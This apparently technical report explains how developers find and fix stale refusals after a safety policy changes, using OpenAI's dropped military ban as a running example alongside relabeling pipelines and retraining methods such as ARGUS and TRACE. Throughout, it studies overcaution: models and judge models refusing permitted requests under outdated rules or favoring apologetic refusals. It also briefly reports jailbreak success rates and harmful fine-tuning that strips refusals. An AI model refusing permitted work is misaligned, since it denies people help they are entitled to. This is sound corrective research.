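OpenAI's current rules could produce many of the same refusals. The company still bans weapons development and use, and its behavior specification may require caution about subjects that the usage policy permits. The veterans chose questions that models were likely to refuse, and the paper names violence, terrorism and military technology as typical subjects. GPT-5.2 may therefore be right to refuse some of the 221 questions under the current rules. Outsiders can't check this, because only one of the two additional AI-generated question sets has been released, and the 221 questions have not.

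The results also fit poorly with the theory that the refusals are left over from a ban deleted in 2024. If they were, newer models should refuse less often as fresh data dilutes the old, but GPT-5.2 refused more than the older GPT-4.1. Stale labels could still be the cause, since an old moderation model or grader could keep producing new refusals, but a deliberate increase in caution would explain the result at least as well.

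Usage rules also don't predict refusals across companies. Meta's license forbids most customers from using Llama for military purposes, yet Llama 4 Scout answered more than half of the questions. OpenAI's policy has no such general ban, but its models answered very few.

To find the cause, OpenAI's policy staff would first have to label the 221 questions under the current rules. If GPT-5.2 refused many that the staff marked as permitted, OpenAI could train two copies of a model, one with the suspected old examples and one without, and compare them. OpenAI has not published such a test.

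Models refused far fewer questions in another military test. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, the rules of engagement and military ethics. One question is about which legal limit applies to an attack that will probably kill 15 civilians. No model refused more than 1.7% of the questions. GPT-5 Mini refused none and got 94.3% right, although it refused 94.7% of the veterans' questions. DeepSeek R1, which refused the least of the general-purpose models in the EdgeRunner test, refused seven.

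The difference probably comes from the questions. Johns and colleagues reviewed theirs by hand to avoid violence, and picking a legal principle from three options is unlike asking for help with a military operation. GPT-5 Mini evidently doesn't refuse everything with a military theme. A developer testing for the deleted ban would need questions that fall between these two sets, on topics such as supply planning, repairs and training schedules, which the old ban covered but the current rules on weapons and harm don't.

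There appear to be no public results for newer models on the veterans' questions. The nearest substitute is an oral exam from April 2026, in which the US Army War College (2026) had panels of military and civilian faculty examine ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.2. No examiner failed any of them. A model that refused most of the questions would probably have failed, but the exam tests strategic knowledge and was not designed to measure refusals.

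### Anthropic's election tests

Anthropic has changed its rules on elections more than once, and it publishes test results on the subject. Its *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) reports tests on 300 harmful requests, such as attempts to create election misinformation, paired with 300 legitimate ones, such as requests for campaign content. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to 100% of the 600 prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%, which is about one error. The post presents the system prompt and monitoring as additional protection after release, so these scores apparently reflect the models' trained behavior.

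By the calculation for 300 prompts, a perfect score puts Opus 4.7's true rates of wrong refusal and harmful compliance each below about 1%. Both limits apply only to requests like those in the test. Longer exchanges were harder. In simulated conversations that followed the tactics of influence operations step by step, Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time, and Sonnet 4.6 did so 90% of the time.

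Anthropic labeled these prompts while its September 2025 policy was in force. Most labels, including those for voting misinformation and honest campaign speeches, would stay the same under the November 2026 policy. The clearest candidates for a new label are requests for openly signed letters personalized for each voter, which were among the harmful prompts in April.

A few labels might change in the other direction if any of the legitimate prompts asked for material that the new section on deceptive campaigns covers more clearly than the older rules did.

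Anthropic has not published the 600 prompts, so the number of affected labels is unknown and could be zero. Suppose 12 of the harmful prompts asked for openly signed, personalized letters. Opus 4.7 must have refused all 12 to get its perfect score. With corrected labels, the same responses would score 98%, which still looks excellent, even though the model would have failed every prompt whose right answer changed.

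Twelve prompts would also be too few to confirm a repair. Even if a retrained model answered all of them, its true refusal rate for such requests could be as high as 22%. Anthropic would need several hundred new prompts about targeting, and each would have to make clear where the campaign got its data, because the surveillance rules still forbid some profiling.

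## Finding and relabeling the affected examples

If tests show that a model still follows the old rule, the developer has to find and fix the examples that teach it. A safety dataset can contain hundreds of thousands of examples, too many for experts to reread after every revision. Companies that moderate online content have published parts of their methods for finding and fixing outdated examples. The procedure below combines these methods and applies them to a chatbot's training data.

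1. Experts relabel a golden set, a small collection of carefully labeled examples, under the new rule.
2. The team compares the old labels with the new ones to measure the policy delta.
3. It searches the full pool of training data for examples like the ones that changed.
4. Labelers review the search results and repair the affected examples.
5. Experts check a random sample of everything the search did not return, to estimate how many affected examples it missed.

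### Measuring the policy delta on a golden set

*Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing site handles a policy change. Policy experts first relabel the items in its golden set under the new guidelines, so that each item has an old label and a new one. The team then draws a Sankey diagram, a flow chart in which the width of each band shows how many items moved from one label to another. Pinterest does this before changing the people, prompts or models that enforce the rule, so the policy team has a chance to see unintended effects early. In a second stage, it scores every labeler, human or model, against the new labels only.

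For the deletion of OpenAI's military ban, the flow might look like this. The numbers are invented, for a golden set of 500 examples.

| | New label: refuse | New label: answer |
|---|---|---|
| Old label: refuse | 190 | 60 |
| Old label: answer | 4 | 246 |

The 60 examples that move from "refuse" to "answer", including the truck question, are the expected result. The 4 that move from "answer" to "refuse" need an explanation, because deleting a ban shouldn't forbid anything new. They could be old labeling mistakes, or they could result from another edit in the same revision, such as the extension of OpenAI's weapons ban from developing weapons to using them.

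Some labels will also change because experts don't always agree with their own earlier decisions. If they would change 2% of their labels on a second reading, about 10 of the 500 labels would change even under the same policy. A team can measure this by asking the experts to relabel part of the set under the old policy too, without seeing the earlier labels. The comparison that Tian and colleagues describe doesn't include this control.

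Pinterest measures agreement between labelers with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which two labelers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two labelers agree on 90% of examples. If each marks half of them for refusal, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.8, but if each marks 90% for refusal, chance agreement is 82% and kappa is 0.44. Pinterest treats a low kappa as a sign that the policy is ambiguous or that training has failed. When labelers agree with one another but not with the golden set, they probably share a misunderstanding. Labelers all still applying the old rule after a rule change would produce that pattern.

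A golden set shows which kinds of examples change, but not how many of them are in the pool. Pinterest deliberately includes more rare and borderline content in its set than its users normally see, so a change in 12% of the golden labels doesn't mean that 12% of all labels are stale. To widen the set's coverage, the company trains a model to estimate how likely an item is to belong to the set. Experts then label items with low scores, since those are unlike what the set already contains.

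### Searching the pool and counting what the search missed

The team can use the changed golden examples to search for other affected examples. *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li et al., 2026) describes two searches for a moderation system at the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu. One uses embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, to find stored cases similar to a batch of example posts. The other looks for keywords, such as the people or subjects that the revised rule covers. Moderators then inspect the results and update the labels and the recorded reasons for them.

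Each search method would miss some of the examples affected by the military deletion. A keyword search for "battalion" or "convoy" would miss a question about moving 40 tons of water and rations that doesn't mention an army. An embedding search would probably find it, but would also return questions about moving house. If the dataset records a reason for each label, the team can look up "military, refuse" directly, but this misses any example that a labeler filed under violence. The team should search answers as well as refusals, in case the same revision also tightened a rule.

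Suppose the pool has 200,000 examples and the searches return 5,000 of them. Before reviewing all 5,000, the team labels a random sample of 400 and finds that 120, or 30%, need a new label. It should therefore expect about 1,500 changes among the hits. The margin of error at 95% confidence is

1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 400) ≈ 0.045

The true share is therefore probably between 25.5% and 34.5%, or 1,275 to 1,725 changes. The team can use this estimate to plan how many new responses to write and to judge whether the search was broad enough. If 90% of the hits had needed a new label, the search would probably have been too narrow and missed many more affected examples.

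Next, experts check a random 1,000 of the 195,000 examples that the search did not return, and find 2 that the new rule affects. At that rate, the search missed about 390. This estimate is imprecise because it rests on only two cases. An exact calculation gives a range of about 0.02% to 0.72% for the true rate, or roughly 50 to 1,400 missed examples. The search probably found about four-fifths of the affected examples, but it may have found only half.

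Missing 390 examples in a pool of 200,000 may matter, as the earlier calculation for demonstrations shows. If the team rewrites 1,500 refusals as answers but leaves 390 in place, and the model can't tell the two groups apart, fine-tuning would teach it to refuse about 21% of these questions. With 1,400 missed examples the figure would be 48%, and with 50 it would be 3%. In practice, the missed examples may share a feature that hid them from the search, such as slang or another language. The model would then keep refusing mainly the people who write that way.

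A larger audit narrows the range. If experts checked 10,000 examples and found 20, the estimate would still be 390, but the range would shrink to about 240 to 600. The team can get by with fewer checks by sampling heavily from the examples that ranked just below the search's cutoff, sampling lightly from the rest, and estimating each group separately. It can also use each missed example as a new search query, then audit again with a fresh sample.

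Labeling errors can easily spoil this audit. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) notes that when violating content on a platform is rare, false positives are the main source of bias in estimates of its prevalence. If a labeler wrongly flagged 1% of the unaffected examples, the sample of 1,000 would appear to contain 12 affected examples instead of 2, and the team would conclude that it had missed 2,340. An expert should therefore confirm every example that the audit flags.

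The 5,000 hits also need checking after labelers have reviewed them. At Xiaohongshu, reviewers recheck a random 10% of each batch without seeing the first labels, and send the batch back unless agreement exceeds 95%. That standard may be too lenient here. Only 30% of the hits need a new label, so a 5% error rate could leave a sixth of the affected examples mislabeled if all the errors fell among them.

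### ARGUS and the correction of old labels by debate

Reviewing thousands of search results takes a lot of expert time. Tencent's ad moderation system, *ARGUS*, reduces that work by having models debate the old labels. Tencent had added five prohibitions, including bans on ads that exploit parents' anxiety about school admissions and on fake countdowns that rush people into buying. Older ads that broke these rules were still labeled "compliant" because nobody had checked them for such violations. The company's dataset contained about 680,000 ads, of which 32,700 were labeled as breaking a new rule.

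The system has three stages:

1. **Seeding.** Tencent fine-tunes a model on the newly labeled ads plus about 40% of the old data. The old data helps the model retain the earlier rules. Using all of it could drown out the new labels with stale ones.
2. **Correcting old labels.** The seeded model acts as a prosecutor and argues that an old ad breaks a new rule. A second model defends the ad. A third, the umpire, retrieves the relevant policy clauses and some newly labeled examples, then issues a label with a written explanation.
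3. **Finding hidden violations.** The system selects ads that the model classifies as compliant but to which it assigns a fairly high probability of breaking a new rule. The model explains its doubts in the role of a skeptic, the prosecutor and defender make their arguments, and the umpire decides.

In the last two stages, reinforcement learning trains the model to reproduce the umpire's decisions:

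reward = (1 if the label matches the umpire's, otherwise 0) + similarity to the umpire's explanation

One of the disputed ads promised to teach six years of elementary school math in 15 days. The prosecutor called this a false claim that preyed on parents. The defender replied that the ad used a figure of speech and did not explicitly guarantee admission to a school. The umpire ruled the ad a violation, citing the promise of a shortcut and the clause on tutoring.

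The table compares the finished system with four alternatives built on the same 8-billion-parameter model. Recall is the share of violations that a system catches, and precision is the share of flagged ads that are violations. Elastic weight consolidation is a training method that limits changes to the weights most important for earlier tasks.

| Training | Recall, new rules | Precision, new rules | Recall, old rules |
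|---|---|---|---|
| Old data only | 44.3% | 37.4% | 85.8% |
| New labels only | 74.8% | 77.4% | 43.2% |
| New labels and 40% of old data | 73.3% | 75.3% | 78.5% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 74.1% | 76.0% | 79.4% |
| ARGUS | 83.6% | 79.5% | 84.1% |

When trained on the new labels alone, the model learned the new rules but lost half of its performance on the old ones. ARGUS did better than every alternative on the new rules and almost matched the old model on the old rules. Its recall on the new rules rose from 73.3% after seeding to 79.2% after the correction of old labels and 83.6% after the search for hidden violations. Without the defender, precision fell to 68.4% because the system flagged too many acceptable ads.

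Tencent also tried the system on a small share of its live traffic. The rate at which violations got through fell from 1.42% to 0.92%, and the false positive rate also fell slightly. Results on a public dataset of Chinese memes were much weaker. With one category of meme treated as newly banned, ARGUS caught 48.2% of violations, compared with 43.5% for a model trained on the new labels alone.

These results measure the final classifier, so they are only indirect evidence that the umpire's labels were right. A developer that wanted to reuse the labels to train a chatbot would have to compare a sample of them with experts' decisions.

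All of Tencent's revisions added prohibitions, and the system would need changes to handle a loosened rule. Its last stage searches only items that the model classifies as compliant, so it would miss stale refusals, which the model classifies as forbidden. A developer would have to search the refused requests instead and select those to which the model assigns a fairly high probability of being allowed. The defender would then argue against the old label and the prosecutor for it.

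The umpire's job would also be harder. An ad that breaks a new prohibition is a violation regardless of the other rules, so the umpire can consider the new clause alone. When a developer deletes a ban, a request becomes permissible only if no other rule forbids it, so the umpire would need the whole policy. If it saw only the deletion of "military and warfare", it might approve the second officer's request to choose which building to strike.

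Some evidence on loosened rules comes from Xiaohongshu, where Lu and colleagues took 50,000 posts about conflict between men and women and introduced four exemptions, including one for factual posts about a single person. The exemptions changed the labels of 10,000 posts. A fine-tuned model's average precision fell from 77.2% to 65.1% under the new policy. The *CaseLaw* system, which classifies a post by a vote among similar stored cases, fell only from 84.6% to 82.9% after the researchers updated the labels of those cases. But moderators had checked every post for exemptions, so the experiment shows the value of correct new labels but doesn't measure how many of the 10,000 posts a search or a debate between models would have found.

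### Model labelers that follow their own rules

A developer could also give the new policy to a single model and ask it to relabel all 5,000 hits. But that model has its own safety training, perhaps under the rule the developer just dropped, and may follow that training instead of the policy in its prompt.

*Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models apply the definitions they receive. The researchers shuffled the definitions in labeling instructions, so that the definition of a rally, for example, might appear under the name "march". A model that followed the instructions would then label a rally as a march. On news reports about protests, the small open model Mistral-7B followed the shuffled definitions in 10.75% of cases and kept to the original meanings in 55.80%. On sentences from party platforms, the figures were 3.24% and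 30.25%, and most of the other answers fit neither version.

Fine-tuning on human labels increased the models' reliance on the original meanings by 4.6 to 29.4 percentage points in all six combinations of model and dataset. A model trained on a developer's old labels is therefore a poor choice for applying new ones. Examples in the prompt can reinforce either the old definitions or the new ones. When Mishra and colleagues included examples labeled according to the shuffled definitions, the models followed those definitions much more often, so the examples a developer shows a labeler should have corrected labels.

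Shuffling names is an odder task than moving the boundary of a rule, so these percentages probably overstate the problem for policy revisions. *PolicyShiftGuard* is a closer comparison because it tests models on the same image under two different policies, and it gives credit only if the model is right both times. On a scale of 0 to 100, Gemini 3 Flash scored 50.6, GPT-5.4 scored 45.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 18.8. Newer models may do better, but a developer can't assume that a capable model will change its decision when the policy changes.

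Some labeling errors are biased toward refusals. FitzGerald and colleagues traced the misread answers in their military test to the judge model's safety training. The judge detected unsafe content and then misunderstood its task. A labeler with this fault could mark the answer "eight trucks" as a refusal, which would make the label useless.

An apology can have a similar effect. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) added only an apology to the start of a response and asked 11 judge models which version was safer. The correct answer was always a tie. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with the apology 97 percentage points more often than the original, and GPT-4o chose it 83 points more often. One model, Command R, chose the original more often. These judges are now old, but the test is still useful because stale refusals tend to begin with an apology. Judges that agreed more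 often with human labelers were not necessarily harder to fool, and combining several judges reduced the bias but did not remove it.

A model may also decline to label an example. In a preliminary experiment for *AfriGuard* (2026), a safety project for African languages, up to 70% of judgments on unsafe prompts in those languages failed or were blocked, even though the researchers had explicitly asked the models to act as judges. If a relabeling program keeps the old label whenever the new one is missing, each of these failures leaves an example labeled under the old policy.

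Whether a model labeler flags too much or too little depends on both the model and the prompt. In Pinterest's comparison on adult content, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught more violations than a single non-expert human, by 22.5 percentage points, but its false positive rate was 47.7 points higher. GPT-5, with a prompt designed to limit false positives, had about the same false positive rate as the human but caught fewer violations, by 10.3 points. The Gemini labeler would tend to leave outdated refusals in place after a rule was loosened, and the GPT-5 labeler would tend to miss newly forbidden answers after a rule was tightened.

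A developer can check a model labeler for these faults before using it:

- Score it separately on the golden examples whose labels changed. In the golden set above, a labeler that ignored the new rule completely would still match 436 of the 500 new labels, or 87.2%. On the 64 that changed, it would score zero.
- Give it each golden example once with the old policy and once with the new. Its decision should change on those 64 and stay the same on the rest.
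- Add an apology to some of the answers and see whether the labels change.
- Compare it with a model from another family. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) used one judge from the Llama family and one from the Qwen family, to reduce the risk that both had the same safety habits.
- Have it label everything twice, under two wordings of the same policy, and review the mismatches by hand, as Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues did in *CoPE* (2025).

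Two models can still agree on the same mistake, so experts should look at some of the examples on which all the labelers agree.

### Choosing between relabeling, regenerating and retiring

How to repair an example depends mainly on whether it already contains a response that fits the new rule. The table applies the earlier definitions to the common cases.

| Example | After loosening | After tightening |
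|---|---|---|
| Moderation label on a prompt | Relabel | Relabel |
| Ranking with a good answer and a good refusal | Relabel | Relabel |
| Ranking with refusals only | Regenerate, adding an answer | Usually no change |
| Ranking with answers only | Usually no change | Regenerate, adding a refusal |
| Demonstration of the old behavior | Regenerate | Regenerate |
| Case that the new rule leaves unclear | Retire | Retire |

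Relabeling is the repair that takes the least work, but reversing an old ranking can introduce new errors. Under the military ban, the labeler gave every answer to the truck question the lowest score, 1, whether or not it was correct. If the candidates included both "eight trucks" and "eighty trucks", reversing the order would put both above the refusal but leave them tied, so the reward model would learn nothing about which answer is correct. Someone has to compare the answers on their merits, which labelers had no reason to do under the old rule.

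Regenerating takes more work because the new response has to be good as well as permitted. A writer who knows nothing about military logistics may produce a plausible but wrong plan for a convoy. A model can write the first draft, but the developer has to check that the draft doesn't repeat the old refusal or go beyond the behavior specification. If the model should help only within limits, the response has to show those limits too.

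The question about trucks that carry artillery shells is a candidate for retiring, at least until the policy team decides whether carrying ammunition counts as help with harm. Retiring requires no writing, but if the team retired all 1,500 stale refusals, the model would have no examples of the correct response to these questions. The reward model in Mu and colleagues' first run had a similar gap, because its training data included too few cases in which a refusal was the wrong choice. Retiring all 5,000 search hits to avoid reviewing them would be worse, because about 3,500 are still correct.

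### Action sequences that stop too early

Agents' action sequences are the hardest examples to repair after a revision loosens a rule. Suppose a supply clerk asks an agent to arrange the ration convoy. In the old training example, the agent opens the inventory, looks up the available trucks, and then refuses because the request is military. The refusal is now wrong, but marking it as wrong doesn't show the agent what to do instead, because the example has no record of the remaining steps, such as reserving the trucks, getting the transport manager's approval and sending out the schedule.

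A writer can't reliably invent those steps, because each one depends on what the software returned after the previous step. The booking system might have shown that only six trucks were free, and the agent would then have needed to plan a second trip. Invented replies could train the agent to expect results that the real software never returns. The developer has to rerun the sequence from a saved copy of the test environment just before step 3 or, if there is no such copy, from the beginning.

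The agent that does the new run must not refuse at the same point. A developer could use a model without safety training, as Mu and colleagues did to write their chatbot responses, or put the new rule in the current model's system prompt and leave that prompt out of the saved example. Either way, someone has to check every step of the new run. A model without safety training might reserve the trucks before getting approval, and the finished schedule would look the same. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* found this problem with labels that cover only the final file.

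Tightening a rule creates the opposite problem, since the old sequence continues past the point where the agent should have stopped. Suppose an agent wrote ten product reviews and then published them on ten sites that it had made to look unrelated, which Anthropic's rules on deceptive campaigns now clearly forbid. The developer can often fix such an example without a new run by replacing the first forbidden step with a refusal and deleting everything after it. But if the user described the whole scheme at the start, the agent should refuse at step 1, because an example cut just before publication would teach it to write all ten reviews first. If part of the job is still allowed, such as publishing honest reviews on a single site under the company's own name, the agent should finish that part, which requires a new run.

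## Retraining the model on the revised data

When a developer retires a stale example, the training program stops using it, but the model keeps what it learned from that example. Training on the old refusal of the army officer's question about trucks slightly changed billions of weights, and every later example changed the same weights again. The program kept no record of how much the refusal contributed to each weight, so the developer can't subtract its effect.

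Further training won't necessarily remove the refusal. If the developer drops the old examples without replacing them, nothing in the data directly rewards answering the officer, and the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model discourages changing the refusal, as it does everything else the model has learned. The developer has to train on examples of the new behavior, start from a model that never learned the old one, or do both.

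### Three ways to change the weights

Developers publish little about what these training runs cost, so the cost and speed entries below are inferences from how much training each choice repeats.

| Choice | Cost | Speed | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train again from a checkpoint that never saw the old data | High: repeats all later training | Slow | Other behavior changes too |
| Continue training the current model on revised data | Medium | Medium | Old refusals survive, or the model forgets other things |
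| Add a small corrective update | Low | Fast | The repair is weaker, and the developer has another part to maintain |

A developer who restarts from a checkpoint that predates the safety training usually uses the pretrained model, which avoids repeating pretraining. Mu and colleagues' system at OpenAI worked this way. The new model can't inherit the old refusals from its starting weights, but it will learn them again from any outdated examples the search missed.

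Continuing from the current model saves work but can damage other abilities. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyAlign*, tested several ways to teach a model a written safety policy. Ordinary fine-tuning on demonstrations made the model safer, but it also refused more harmless prompts and got worse at science and mathematics. Their own method did better:

1. A strong model writes prompts that violate the policy.
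2. The model in training answers each prompt twice, once with the policy in front of it and once without.
3. A filter keeps the prompts on which the policy changes the model's behavior most.
4. Training makes the model without the policy imitate the word probabilities of a copy that can see it.

The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. XSTest measures over-refusal, and a higher score is better.

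| Method | Unsafe responses, average of four tests | XSTest | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 31.5% | 94.4 | 43.8 |
| Policy in the system prompt only | 19.3% | 85.2 | 44.9 |
| Fine-tuning on demonstrations | 8.0% | 81.6 | 38.0 |
| PolicyAlign | 7.0% | 88.8 | 44.6 |

All the training prompts in this method are requests to refuse, so it suits a tightened rule. A developer who wanted to use it after loosening a rule would have to generate newly permitted requests instead, and the filter could then cause trouble. It scores each prompt by this difference:

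score = average log-probability of the model's own response − average log-probability of the response it gives with the policy

Both averages are per token (a word or part of a word), and the model computes both without seeing the policy. If the model refuses the truck question by default but answers it when it sees the new rule, the score is high and the filter keeps the prompt. If the model refuses both times, the two responses are nearly the same, the score is close to zero, and the filter drops the prompt, even though the developer most needs to fix these persistent refusals. A person or another model must write the answers to those prompts.

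The third choice is to leave the original weights unchanged and train a small addition. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) describes a learned prefix, a short series of numbers that the system puts in front of every input. The prefix adds 0.003% to the model's parameters, about a 200th of what a LoRA update adds. It reduces toxic, biased and harmful output somewhat less than LoRA does. The paper presents such patches as interim fixes between major releases. Training one requires a reference model that already behaves well, so a patch for the truck question would need a model that already answers it.

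*TRACE* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a different kind of patch, which restores refusals that a model loses when customers fine-tune it on their own data. This TRACE is unrelated to the relabeling method of the same name described below. Training alternates between simulating a customer's harmful fine-tuning and adjusting the patch to undo the damage. The developer trains one patch per base model and can add it to any customer's version in about half a second. In 12 tests on two open models, the fine-tuned models responded safely to 1–20% of harmful prompts without the patch and 94–100% with it.

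This patch restores whatever refusals its training data contains. If a developer trained the patch before dropping a ban on military use and kept using it afterward, the patch could bring the old refusals back in every customer's model. So after a revision, the developer has to check the training data for its patches, as well as its main dataset, for outdated examples.

### TRACE: reusing old preference pairs

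Sen Sharma, Sanyal and colleagues describe the most detailed published method for retraining after a policy change in *The Realignment Problem* (2025). Their method, TRACE (Triage and Re-align by Alignment Conflict Evaluation), uses a stronger model to sort the current model's old preference data under the new policy, then continues training the current model on that data. They presented a revised version under the same title at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026.

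Each old example has a prompt, a response labelers preferred (the old winner) and one they rejected (the old loser). The stronger model classifies each response as compliant or noncompliant with the new policy.

| Old winner complies | Old loser complies | Action |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Invert the preference |
| No | No | Make both responses less likely |
| Yes | Yes or no | Keep the pair |

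The separate judgments prevent a mistake that a developer could make by reversing every pair whose winner had become wrong. Suppose both responses in a pair are scripts for automated calls that hide the fact that they are automated. After a ban on such calls, reversing the pair would teach the model to prefer the other forbidden script.

When a rule is loosened, the sorting can put a pair in the wrong set. In the officer's pair, the old winner is the apology and the old loser is "eight trucks". If the judge checks only whether a response does something forbidden, both responses comply with the new rule. Sen Sharma and colleagues explain in their conference slides that TRACE keeps such pairs because they contain no new preference. The pair would then go into the set that holds the model to its old behavior, and training would preserve the refusal. To get the pair inverted, the developer has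 to tell the judge that refusing a permitted request is a violation.

**The training objective.** Each of the three actions has its own loss. All but the loss for kept pairs use the same quantity, which measures how much training has changed the probability of a response y:

r(y) = ln(current probability of y / starting probability of y)

For a pair to invert, the loss is

L_invert = −ln σ(β[r(old loser) − r(old winner)])

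where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) and β controls how strongly the loss responds to a change. This is the DPO loss with the two responses swapped, although the first version's introduction and the ICML version's abstract refer to IPO, a related method. At the start of training both r values are zero, so the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. If training makes "eight trucks" 10 times as likely and the apology a tenth as likely, the difference is ln 100, or about 4.6. With a β of 0.1, the loss falls to about 0.49.

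When both responses are wrong, the loss pushes both probabilities down:

L_both wrong = −ln σ(−β r(old winner)) − ln σ(−β r(old loser))

This loss gives the model no example of what to write instead. TRACE can therefore ask a stronger model for a corrected response and use a different loss:

L_corrected = −ln σ(β[r(correction) − r(old winner)])

Sen Sharma and colleagues used this option in their experiments, and no person checked the corrections.

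For a kept pair, the loss is the KL divergence between the starting model and the current one on the old winner:

L_keep = D_KL(starting model ‖ current model)

**The impact score.** TRACE gives more weight to pairs that move the model in the desired direction. It first computes a gradient, the direction in which the weights would have to change, for a small reference batch. It then computes the gradient for each individual pair and multiplies the two:

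w = g_batch · g_pair

Suppose a model had only two weights and the reference batch's gradient was (2, 1). A pair with gradient (1, 1) would score 3, one with (1, −2) would score 0, and one with (−1, 0) would score −2. A small training step on the first pair would lower the loss on the reference batch, a step on the second would leave it roughly unchanged, and a step on the third would raise it.

The program builds the "gold-standard" batch in the pseudocode without any human labeling. About a third of the batch comes from kept pairs and a third from inverted ones. For the rest, the program takes prompts whose two responses were both wrong and pairs each with a compliant response drawn at random from the whole dataset. As written, it could match a request for a call script with an answer about trucks, so this part of the batch may be a poor guide.

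**Changes in the ICML version.** In the first version, the total loss is

total = Σ L_invert + Σ w L_both wrong + α Σ L_keep

where α sets the strength of the last term. Only the pairs with two wrong responses get an impact score. In the ICML version the inverted pairs get one too:

total = Σ w L_invert + Σ w L_both wrong + α Σ L_keep

The new version also replaces negative scores with zero. A negative weight reverses a loss, so the third pair in the example above would have trained the model toward the forbidden responses. Another correction removes the inverted pairs from the kept set. The first version's pseudocode included them there, so one term would have pushed the model away from the old winner while another held it in place.

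The results that appear in both versions, including the baseline comparisons, are the same. Either the first version misdescribed the method the team used, or the team did not rerun those tests.

**Experiments.** The researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B on two datasets:

- From PKU-SafeRLHF, a public set of preference pairs covering 19 kinds of harm, they took 20,000 examples. Their new policy ranked the harms by severity and added exceptions for purposes such as education and therapy.
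- SynthValueBench, which they built themselves, has 20,000 training prompts and 10,000 test prompts under four rules. The revision left the rules on financial crime and intellectual property alone. It reversed the rule against personal attacks, so that the model should give blunt criticism on request, and extended the medical rule to forbid discussing alternative medicine.

They compared TRACE with U2A, a method that makes unwanted responses less likely, and with full retraining on labels that fit the new policy. The figures below are averages over the three models.

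| Measure | Full retraining | TRACE | U2A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the new policy, SynthValueBench | 100.0% | 70.2% | 54.7% |
| Successful attacks using fictional scenarios | 11.3% | 27.3% | 24.6% |
| Successful attacks that suppress refusals | 12.8% | 19.7% | 21.3% |
| HellaSwag, a common-sense test (81.4 before) | 81.3 | 78.2 | 80.8 |

The 100% for full retraining is probably a reference value, since the table labels that row an oracle. Human annotators who compared responses without knowing their source preferred TRACE to U2A in 81.8% of cases on PKU-SafeRLHF, and full retraining to TRACE in 68.2%. The researchers describe this test inconsistently in the first version of the paper. They write that they converted a model from the new policy back to the old one, but that the annotators judged responses by the new policy.

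TRACE closed about a third of the gap between U2A and full retraining, measured by agreement with the new policy on SynthValueBench. The project page for the ICML version states that TRACE closes 81.8% of the gap, but that figure is its win rate against U2A. Attacks using fictional scenarios succeeded more than twice as often against TRACE as against full retraining, although the first version of the paper describes the two as nearly indistinguishable in their resistance to attack.

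The ICML version adds tests of each part of the method on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Version of TRACE | Agreement with new policy | MMLU, a knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 70.7% | 70.2 |
| Without sorting | 58.1% | 70.2 |
| Without impact scores | 62.8% | 69.5 |
| Without the loss for kept pairs | 71.5% | 64.1 |

Sorting the training pairs made the largest difference to policy agreement, and the kept pairs preserved general knowledge. TRACE reached 55.9% agreement with 5,000 examples, compared with 52.2% for ordinary DPO with 20,000. A policy judge scored these responses, and a judge also sorts the training pairs. If the same model does both, its errors in interpreting the policy would raise the score.

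TRACE is useful evidence that a developer can get more from old preference data by sorting it before training than by training on it directly. But about three in ten responses still broke the new policy, so the method looks better suited to a first pass than to a finished release.

### Giving older labels less weight

A developer could try to avoid sorting altogether by trusting recent labels more than old ones. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, adapted DPO for preferences that change over time. Their method, non-stationary DPO, multiplies each pair's loss by a weight that depends on its age:

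loss = Σ γ^(T − t − 1) × (−ln σ(β[r(winner) − r(loser)]))

Here t is the time step at which someone labeled the pair, T is the current time step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. In several experiments the researchers used 100 past time steps and a γ of 0.95. The newest pair, from step 100, gets a weight of 1, a pair from step 51 gets 0.95^49, or about 0.08, and one from step 1 gets about 0.006.

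To simulate a sudden change, they labeled 10,000 pairs with one reward model before a chosen date and a different one after it, then trained Llama 2 7B on the result. They measured how often it ranked new pairs according to the current preferences. When the change was recent and affected most of the labels, their method beat ordinary DPO by as much as 20 percentage points. When 70% or fewer of the labels differed, the two methods did about equally well. Adding the time step to the prompt instead, so that the model could learn the change, made little difference.

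A policy revision usually changes far fewer labels than that. The researchers measured overall accuracy, though, so their results don't show how the method handles a small group of changed cases.

Suppose the dataset contains one question about trucks and one about nerve agents from each of the 100 steps, and the developer dropped its military ban at step 81. The first 80 truck labels favor refusal and the last 20 favor an answer. If all labels are weighted equally, those that follow the current rule carry only 20% of the total weight on trucks. With a γ of 0.95, the recent labels have a total weight of 12.8 and the old ones 7.1, so the current rule's share rises to 64%.

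However, the discount also applies to the nerve agent questions, whose labels are all still correct. Their total weight falls from 100 to about 20. A stale truck refusal from step 80 has a weight of 0.36, more than four times that of a correct nerve agent refusal from step 51. If the developer relabeled the 80 truck examples instead, all 200 examples would be correct and could keep their full weight.

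On the day the rule changes, every truck label in the dataset still favors refusal, so no choice of weights can make the result favor answering.

The paper's theory has the same limitation. It sets γ according to the total change in preferences across the dataset, so a rule that reversed completely gets the same discount as one that never changed. Age is a more reasonable guide when preferences drift gradually and nobody can identify which examples changed, as might happen with taste in tone or humor. After a change to one clause, the developer knows what changed and can use the policy delta instead.

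### Adding rules without losing the earlier ones

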